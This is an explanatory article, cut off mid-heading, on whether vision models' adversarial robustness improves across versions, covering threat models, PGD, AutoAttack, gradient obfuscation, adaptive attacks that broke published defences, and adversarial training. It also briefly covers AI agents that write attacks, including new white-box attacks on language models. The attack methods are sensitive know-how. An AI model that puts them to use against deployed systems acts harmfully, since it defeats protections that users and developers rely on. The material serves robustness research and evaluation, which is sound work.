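# Does the adversarial robustness of vision models improve from one version to the next?

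## What adversarial robustness is and how versions can be compared

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input on purpose to make it fail. Vision models take an image and name what it shows, find objects in it, match a face or answer a question about it. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a model err, though a person would still read it correctly. Some attackers change the pixels of an image file by amounts too small to notice. Others put printed patterns or objects in front of a camera. Newer vision models usually do better than older ones on ordinary test images, but whether they are also harder to fool deliberately has to be tested separately, and the result depends a great deal on how the tester sets up the comparison.

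### The first examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda" and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" (as described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), although the two photographs look the same to a person.

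The model's own gradients supplied the direction of each move. For every pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and moved it that way:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $J$ the error that training tries to reduce, and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. They explain why such small steps are enough with simple arithmetic. The output of a unit that adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$ can shift by $\epsilon m n$ if every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. No pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and their effects add up.

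The term is a year older. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a wrong label of their choosing. They made the classifier AlexNet label a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the effect.

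They also found that some altered images that fool one model also fool another. They split a set of handwritten digits into halves, trained one network on each, and computed altered digits that the first network got wrong every time. The second network got 5.9% of them wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the distortions by about 40%, it got 43% wrong, against 2.7% for similarly enlarged noise. Retraining therefore changes which images fool a model, but some of the old ones may still work.

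### What a test has to state

A robustness figure is meaningful only alongside the limits on the attacker, called the threat model, because any classifier fails if attackers can change the image however they like. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Most studies limit the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε, which is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks them but may be allowed to send the model images and see its outputs.

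Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f,\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x'_i:\;\|x'_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $x_i$ are the $N$ test images, with correct labels $y_i$. The double bars stand for the largest change to any pixel value, and the last term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if no permitted change produces an error. Carlini and colleagues define robustness by the worst loss within the budget. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, their measure equals one minus the robust accuracy.

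Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 images with ε = 8/255. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower it by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The model gets 9,400 of the unaltered images right, a clean accuracy of 94%. The attack then finds permitted changes that cause errors on 2,300 of those, leaving 7,100 correct and a robust accuracy of 71%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants, is 2,300 out of 9,400, or 24.5%. But as Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on whether an image that the model got wrong from the start counts as an adversarial example. If it does, the rate for the same model and attack is 2,900 out of 10,000, or 29%.

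The figure of 71% is also only an upper bound. If the images are 32 by 32 pixels, each has 3,072 colour values, and each value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single picture has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted variants. That is too many to check, so testers search for variants that the model misclassifies. A better search may break some of the 7,100 images that survived, but it can't restore any of the 2,300 already broken. A new version can therefore look more robust than the old one just because the search worked less well on it.

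*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, lists a large ConvNeXt network trained to withstand attack. Its clean accuracy is 78.8% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and its robust accuracy is 60.1% at ε = 4/255.

Some studies report the drop in accuracy instead, and the two measures can favour different models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares two language models that accept images. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy under attack than LLaVA-1.5, but it also started with lower accuracy. A model that starts lower can lose less accuracy and still give fewer correct answers under attack than the other model.

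### Ordinary noise is a different test

Researchers also often use "robustness" to mean tolerance of pictures that are accidentally grainy, blurred or badly lit. That tolerance is an average over many disturbed pictures, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst picture within the budget. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one is not limited to those odds.

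The earliest experiments showed that classifiers withstand random noise better than changes designed to fool them. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about one sixteenth as large, but designed for that particular network, made it misclassify every digit. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random changes mostly cancel out when a unit in the network adds them up. They also tested whether training on noisy images protects a digit classifier from attack. With ordinary training, the classifier got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Training on noisy digits gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

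A model can therefore get better at handling noise and weather and still be very vulnerable to attacks. Meta's DINO family of image models seems to be an example. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, down from 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv2 was already good at handling such changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models on random noise, masks, corruptions and changes of style, and DINOv2 beat some models trained on much larger collections of images. Yet *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable" to white-box attacks. DINOv3's better ImageNet-C score isn't evidence either way about whether that weakness has shrunk.

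*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tests models against disturbances that were not fitted to them. It calls all six tests black-box attacks, so a reader who goes by paper titles can easily mistake its results for robustness to attacks fitted to the model. In these tests, a tenfold increase in model size cut the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by 3.2%.

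### What counts as a successive version

Researchers mean at least three things when they compare earlier and later models.

One kind of series takes the best research model of each year. It tracks what the field can do, but its members may come from different laboratories and share neither design nor training data. The choice of models also depends on whether "best" means most accurate or most robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models built to withstand attack with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model had reached 91.0% clean accuracy by 2022, while the robust models of the strongest year, 2024, averaged 77.35% clean accuracy. The yearly record holders for accuracy and for robustness are largely different models, so improvement in the robust ones is little evidence of improvement in the accurate ones.

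Another is the numbered releases of one model family, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3. Comparing these is closer to what a user wants to know when deciding whether to upgrade. But a new release usually changes several things at once (size, data, training method), so the comparison alone can't show which change caused a difference in robustness. Google's Inception classifiers are an early example. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports results for a short two-step attack fitted to each model, with a budget of 16/256. Inception v4 did somewhat better than Inception v3, getting 78.5% of images wrong compared with 86.3%.

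The third meaning is the replacement of one deployed model by another behind the same service, possibly under the same name. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) study this as a defense in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*. After an attacker steals a deployed model's weights, the owner replaces it with a version that has the same design and main training data, plus some synthetic images meant to change its weak points. In a sequence of eight such versions trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, altered images computed on one version fooled another 19% of the time on average. The defense weakened as the attacker collected more versions, and an attacker who combined all seven earlier ones fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. The goal was only to resist attacks computed on earlier versions, which is less demanding than resisting an attacker who has the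 current version's weights.

### Fixed, transferred and refitted attacks

Whichever meaning applies, the tester still has to decide where the attacked images come from.

With a fixed attack, every model gets the same altered images, prepared without access to any of the models. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that worked this way. Entrants submitted attack programs and defended classifiers separately, and the organisers ran all the defences on all the attacked images, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that hurt it most. The defence in 24th place averaged 87.2% and never fell below 53.6%. It therefore ranks above the winner if each is scored by its worst attack,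 even though no attack was designed for either. The winner used a filter that removes suspicious noise, and Kurakin and colleagues report that such defences fail against an attacker who has full access and knows about them.

A transferred attack is computed on an older or otherwise accessible model, the surrogate, and then run on the version under test. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) altered ImageNet pictures using four models available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tested later models on them. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, and a vision transformer from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, although clean accuracy had risen only from 76% to 83%. The improvement was uneven (one model from 2018 got 49% and one from 2019 got 26%), but the trend was upward.

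I think it is safer to attribute this to the later models being less like the four from 2015 than to five years of growing robustness. The vision transformer, for instance, has a quite different design from the convolutional networks that served as surrogates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that CLIP, a newer model that withstood older attacks on face recognition, is still vulnerable and that someone could build an attack for it. The choice of surrogate also affects how robust a target looks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer much better when the surrogate is a model trained on attacked images.

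With a refitted attack, the tester computes the altered images anew for each version, within the same budget. Only this design approximates the formula for robust accuracy, provided the attack is fitted well. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows how much the result depends on the fitting. It compares two retrained variants of Inception v3, one trained on attacks against itself and the other partly on attacks computed on other models. The first variant made fewer errors under a one-step attack fitted to each (26.6% against 43.3%), but the second did better under the worst of a set of transferred attacks (33.4% against 40.8%). When the researchers added a small random step to the fitted attack, the first variant's error jumped to 64.8%, and the second's was similar. The first variant had appeared to lead because the original fitted attack missed many of the altered images that fool it.

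The panda paper shows a milder form of the same problem. Its digit classifier trained on attacked images had an error of 17.9% under a white-box attack, which was computed on the classifier itself, but 19.6% under a transferred attack, which was computed on its predecessor. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that transferred attacks succeed less often than white-box ones. Here the transferred attack succeeded slightly more often, so the white-box attack cannot have found the worst case.

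The following numbers are invented, but they show how one pair of models can come out in opposite orders.

| Images shown to both versions | Old version, correct | New version, correct | Better version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 90% | 93% | New |
| Fixed set with noise and blur | 71% | 82% | New |
| Attack computed on the old version | 20% | 64% | New |
| Attack computed on the new version | 58% | 11% | Old |
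| Attack refitted to each version | 20% | 11% | Old |

The large improvement in the third row is misleading because the old version faced an attack made for it, while the new version faced an attack made for something else. The fourth row has the opposite bias. Only the last row compares the two versions under equally strong attacks, and there the new version does worse, even though it does better on clean pictures and on noise.

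Transferred attacks are still the right test for some purposes. Fawkes, a tool that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues examined, alters photographs before people post them, so that face recognition systems built from those photographs will misidentify the people in them. Once someone has copied a photograph from the web, its owner can no longer change the alteration, so it has to work on every later model. An updated Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed on MagFace, a newer model. By contrast, when a model is already in service, its developer has committed to a version, and an attacker can study it before choosing what to send.

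## Methods for finding weaknesses

Nobody can check every permitted variant of an image, so a robustness figure reflects only what one search found. Search methods differ mainly in how much access to the model they need. Some use its gradients, some use only its scores or final answers, and some need no access because they search on a similar model instead.

### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box tests start from projected gradient descent (PGD). Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda in a single step. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, looking for the permitted image with the highest loss:

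$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The search starts from a random image within the budget and repeats one update, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write for a per-pixel budget as

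$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection, Proj, takes every value that has left its permitted range and replaces it with the nearest permitted one. (The method keeps the name "descent" from ordinary optimisation, although these steps climb.)

An invented example shows one update. An image has three colour values, 120, 64 and 250. The budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. The classifier chooses between two labels, and its margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, is 2.0 on the original image. Each unit added to the first value lowers the margin by 0.10, each unit added to the second raises it by 0.20, and each unit added to the third lowers it by 0.05. The cross-entropy loss for a margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. After a random start and three updates, the values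 are 127, 58 and 251. The margin has shrunk to 0.05 and the loss is 0.67, so the model still barely classifies the image correctly.

| Original value | Permitted range | Before the update | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.049 | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 56 to 72 | 58 | −0.098 | 56 | 56 |
| 250 | 242 to 255 | 251 | +0.024 | 253 | 253 |

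The update uses only the signs of the gradient, raising the first and third values by 2 and lowering the second by 2. The first value is now 129, which is 9 above the original, so the projection reduces it to 128. The margin is now −0.55, the loss is 1.01, and the model picks the wrong label.

A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with ten labels and two altered versions of the same picture. In one version, the model gives the correct label 30.25% and the strongest wrong label 20.24%, so the answer is still right even though the loss is 1.196. In the other, the correct label has 34.74% and a wrong label has 57.45%, so the attack succeeds with a lower loss of 1.057. A search that maximises cross-entropy will select the harmless image, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label and not on how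 the rest is divided among the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues therefore first lower the probability of the correct label and then, in later stages, raise that of the strongest wrong label.

### AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester has to choose a loss, a step size and a number of steps, and bad choices make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed these choices in advance and combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack:

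1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with a step size that adjusts itself. The first step size is twice the budget. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best image so far.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn.
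3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, instead of the worst error within a given budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients, only the model's scores.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

The second loss is there because of a numerical problem. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it can push the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy's gradient to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

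$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the correct label, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the top three scores are 9, 7 and 4 and the first belongs to the correct label, the DLR is −2/5, and multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 classifier from 2019 with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, APGD-CE left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, while the targeted DLR attack left only 41.16%.

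Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Searching with scores or labels alone

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), attacks a model by trial and error. The program first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the pixel values in each by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it by the full budget in a random direction, and sends the result to the model. It keeps the change if the margin of the correct label has fallen and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink on a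 fixed schedule that halves their area eight times in a run of 10,000 tries. In an image 224 pixels wide, a first square covering 5% of the area would be 50 pixels across, and the smallest squares would be 3 pixels across.

Score-based attacks need the model's score for every label. Decision-based attacks need only the final label, and work by moving along the border between a right and a wrong answer. They take many more queries, but Tramèr and colleagues say they can do as well as gradient attacks if run until they stop improving. Neither kind depends on the gradient, so both are useful for checking whether a gradient attack has missed something.

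### Transferred attacks and patches

Transferred attacks are easy to run, but withstanding them is weak evidence that a model is robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Attacks may transfer poorly even from a surrogate of the same design, because two networks trained from different random starts can represent images quite differently. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to pick a surrogate as similar to the target as possible and to prefer altered images that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. Transferred attacks work much better when the tester can turn the target itself into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack.

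An adversarial patch has to work in photographs whose conditions its maker doesn't control. The attacker may use any colours, since the limit is on the patch's area and not on ε, but the camera will see the patch from different distances and angles and in different light. A pattern made for one photograph may fail in the next. The attacker can therefore optimise the average over many conditions:

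$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(A(x,p,t)),y)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $t$ is one combination of viewpoint and lighting from a set $T$, and $A$ is the operation that places the pattern in the photograph $x$ under those conditions. For each update, the program draws a batch of random conditions, computes how the pattern would look in each, and averages the gradients. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The general technique is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also uses it against defences with random components.

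Suppose one pattern raises the loss to 6.0 from the front but only to 0.2 from each of three oblique angles, while another raises it to 2.0 from all four. The averages are 1.65 and 2.0, so the search selects the second pattern. The set $T$ is part of the threat model. If it contains only daylight scenes, the result is weak evidence about headlights at night. A fair comparison of two model versions needs the same patch area, the same $T$ and a new patch for each version.

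### How a defence can hide its gradients

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one image, so a defence can make it useless without removing any adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this by rounding the final scores of an undefended network very finely. The answers stay practically the same, so the images that fooled the network before still fool it. But the rounded scores are flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero or undefined and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker who compares the scores at two points slightly further apart can still tell in which direction to change the image.

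Researchers also hide gradients by accident. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that applied an exponential to its scores and then a logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable, and the defence failed once the team removed both operations. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient hiding in models with no rounding or other non-differentiable part, so making every part differentiable does not rule out the problem.

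Athalye and colleagues describe three causes and a way around each. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation for that part when computing the gradient. If the part is a filter that changes the image only slightly, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages over them with EOT. If the defence is a long chain of computations in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't pass through the chain.

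Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the other two, Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

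Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented them all. By then, researchers tested nearly every new defence with some kind of adaptive attack, which almost nobody had done in 2017. But many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what the new one required.

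The defences that withstand this testing also have limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly with model size, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mathematical guarantees of robustness exist, but typically only for changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

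### Building and checking an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues first study the defence's paper and source code, looking for reasons other than robustness that existing attacks might fail. They then try to find the simplest attack that overcomes those obstacles, often by targeting one component of the defence or changing the loss function.

A defence called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to each input and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its paper reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce unusual images. PGD produces images on which the classifier is unusually confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images right beside the border between labels, where a little noise changes the answer. So instead of maximising the loss, they took an ordinary picture of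 another class, recorded the classifier's scores for it, and altered the input until its scores matched. The defence then detected only 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a variant with ten sources of noise. When they also averaged over the noise with EOT, it detected none, and the classifier got every image wrong.

The attack needs checking as well. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the number of steps and confirm that this breaks no further images, and to confirm that larger budgets break more. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are hidden:

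- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate;
- an unlimited budget doesn't bring robust accuracy down to zero.

The last of these is the easiest to apply. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so every classifier's robust accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports an attack with that budget that left one small network with 16% robust accuracy. This showed that the attack was failing, and the researchers went on to refine a different one.

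The five checks can reveal a flawed robustness test, but passing them all doesn't prove that the test is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about defences that add random noise inside the network.

### Two entries on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found with any attack. On its list for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the two figures are identical for 83 of the 99 entries and differ by more than one percentage point for only four. AutoAttack may usually be good enough for these models, most of which rely on adversarial training. It may also be that few people have tried other attacks on most of them.

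One of the four is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020 that hides gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest values, for example the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at any one point is of little use. The claimed accuracy under attack was 52.4% for the model on the list, but AutoAttack cut this to 18.50%. In Croce and Hein's results for the separate attacks, FAB broke no images, APGD-CE left 39.99% correct and the targeted DLR attack left 32.34%. Square Attack left only 20.44% even though it uses much less information about the model, a clear warning sign that the hidden gradients were weakening the other attacks. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE later reduced the accuracy to 7.40%.

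Even 7.40% may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defence. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. This reduced the network's accuracy under attack to 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% claimed in the defence's original paper. They conclude that k-Winners-Take-All makes adversarial training worse, because the attack used in training can't find the images the model needs to learn from.

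The other case compares two versions of one model. In 2021, researchers took an adversarially trained network and added a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the new model had a robust accuracy of 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original network, so the block seemed to add almost five points. Then someone computed attacked images on the original network and ran them on the new one. Those images and AutoAttack together reduced the new model's robust accuracy to 64.20%. The best-known figure for the original network is 66.56%, so the new model is actually more than two points worse. This moves it from what would be fourth place on the current list to sixteenth. AutoAttack ranked the two models in the wrong order even though it had been refitted to both with identical settings.

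### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

A more recent defence shows that these problems continued after 2020. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that doesn't use adversarial training. It makes copies of the image at four resolutions, adds random noise and small shifts to each, and gives the whole stack to the network at once. It also takes predictions from several layers inside the network, because when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still classify it as a dog.

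The CrossMax rule combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across the layers. Each label then gets its third-highest score, or another fixed rank, so one very confident layer can't determine the answer alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 kinds of object, both under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They also found that changes optimised against the model looked meaningful to people, with cat-like features appearing when the target was "cat", and took this as a sign of real robustness.

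Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its public code and attacked it. First they checked the original evaluation with a test that has a known answer. The tester retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then sees whether the attack finds it. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger one in stages:

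| Attack | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-100, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the random choices (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

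The biggest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack, then running the attacked images on the real defence. This is a transfer attack whose surrogate is the target with one part swapped. Every technique in the table was already known.

The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of their report. Their attack ran in several stages, and the program measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found changes as large as 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

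Fort argues that the defence keeps some real robustness when attackers stay within the limit. This is right in a narrow sense, because its 11% robust accuracy is above the 0% of an ordinary classifier on RobustBench, but it is far below the 44.04% listed there for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2018. The new test used only 100 images per dataset, so the CIFAR-10 figure has a standard error of about three points, which is small compared with the fall from 62% to 11%. The test didn't cover the larger models behind the 72% claim or the versions combined with adversarial training, because those were not public.

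### Attacks written by AI agents

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate the process. But *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that partly automates it by searching, for each defence, through combinations of known attack techniques, all designed by people. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better.

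Language models can in principle do the rest of the job, including reading a defence's code and guessing what is wrong with it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce images that defeat those defences. Success on defences written as homework-style exercises was evidently a poor guide to success on researchers' actual code. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences, while a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

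Those percentages describe models from early 2025 and are a lower bound on what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new white-box attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones, though these attacks target language models, not vision models.

Adaptive attacks that take less effort would help most with the comparison that is usually missing, in which the tester refits the attack to every version. But if the attacking agent improves between one year's test and the next, the newer model will look weaker than it should, so the tester has to attack the old version again with the improved agent.

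### Is progress becoming harder to measure?

In *Position*, an ICML paper mainly about language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks are harder to study in these models than in image classifiers, an easier case that the field has not solved even after ten years. With image classifiers, an error is a wrong label, the attacker has a fixed budget, and gradients guide the search. With language models, they argue, whether a reply is "harmful" is a matter of judgement, attackers may write anything they like, and text comes in discrete pieces that gradient methods handle badly, so people often find better attacks than programs do. Many of the leading models are also reached through an interface, and the company can change them without notice.

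For image classifiers with a fixed budget, the cases above don't show measurement getting harder. Zhang and colleagues published their re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" within about three months, using existing tools, and Fort then caught their error. Under the same standard attack, robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for the 2018 network to 73.71% for the best-placed RobustBench entry. Measuring robustness here is laborious and easy to get wrong, as it already was in 2018.

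With a multimodal model, a tester can avoid having to define harm by asking a question with one right answer, such as which animal a picture shows, and can limit the changes to the pixels as before. If the weights are public, the tester can also attack through the image using gradient search, because pixel values, unlike text, are close enough to continuous.

Only the part of the argument about closed models still holds, and it matters for comparing versions. The neural ODE result could be corrected because both networks were still available when someone thought of a better attack. If a company has withdrawn the old version, or changed it without saying so, nobody can run the better attack on it.

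Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than their predecessors, but they distinguish preventing typical failures from withstanding the worst case, where they see little improvement. The gap between the two can be wide even in the simpler image problem. On CIFAR-100, the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence misclassified 52% of the images under AutoAttack and more than 85% under the adaptive attack.

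## Leaderboards of models trained to be robust

The longest record of adversarial robustness over time covers classifiers trained specifically to withstand attack. Almost all of them use adversarial training, and RobustBench compares them using the same set of attacks. The best of these classifiers have become much more robust since 2018. How far this improvement applies to other vision models depends on how researchers achieved it.

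### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts them to reduce its error on the worst permitted version of each image. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For a per-pixel budget it is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

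Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the training set, $\delta$ for the change to an image and $L$ for the loss. The maximisation is the attacker's search for the most harmful change, and the minimisation is the developer's search for weights that keep the loss low even then. In practice the training program repeats four steps:

1. It takes a batch of training images.
2. It runs a few steps of PGD on each image, using the model's current weights.
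3. It updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
4. It discards the altered images and takes the next batch.

The program discards old adversarial images because every update changes which images fool the model. If it kept reusing them, the model could learn to handle those images and stay vulnerable to others.

Suppose that weights A give a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered picture and 3.0 on its worst permitted version, while weights B give 0.4 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). Ordinary training selects A, whereas adversarial training selects B even though B does worse on the unaltered picture.

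Each PGD step needs a pass through the network and back. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Developers therefore keep the inner search short, often between one and ten steps. A short search only approximates the worst case, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness, and testers still have to test the finished model with stronger attacks.

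### What RobustBench accepts

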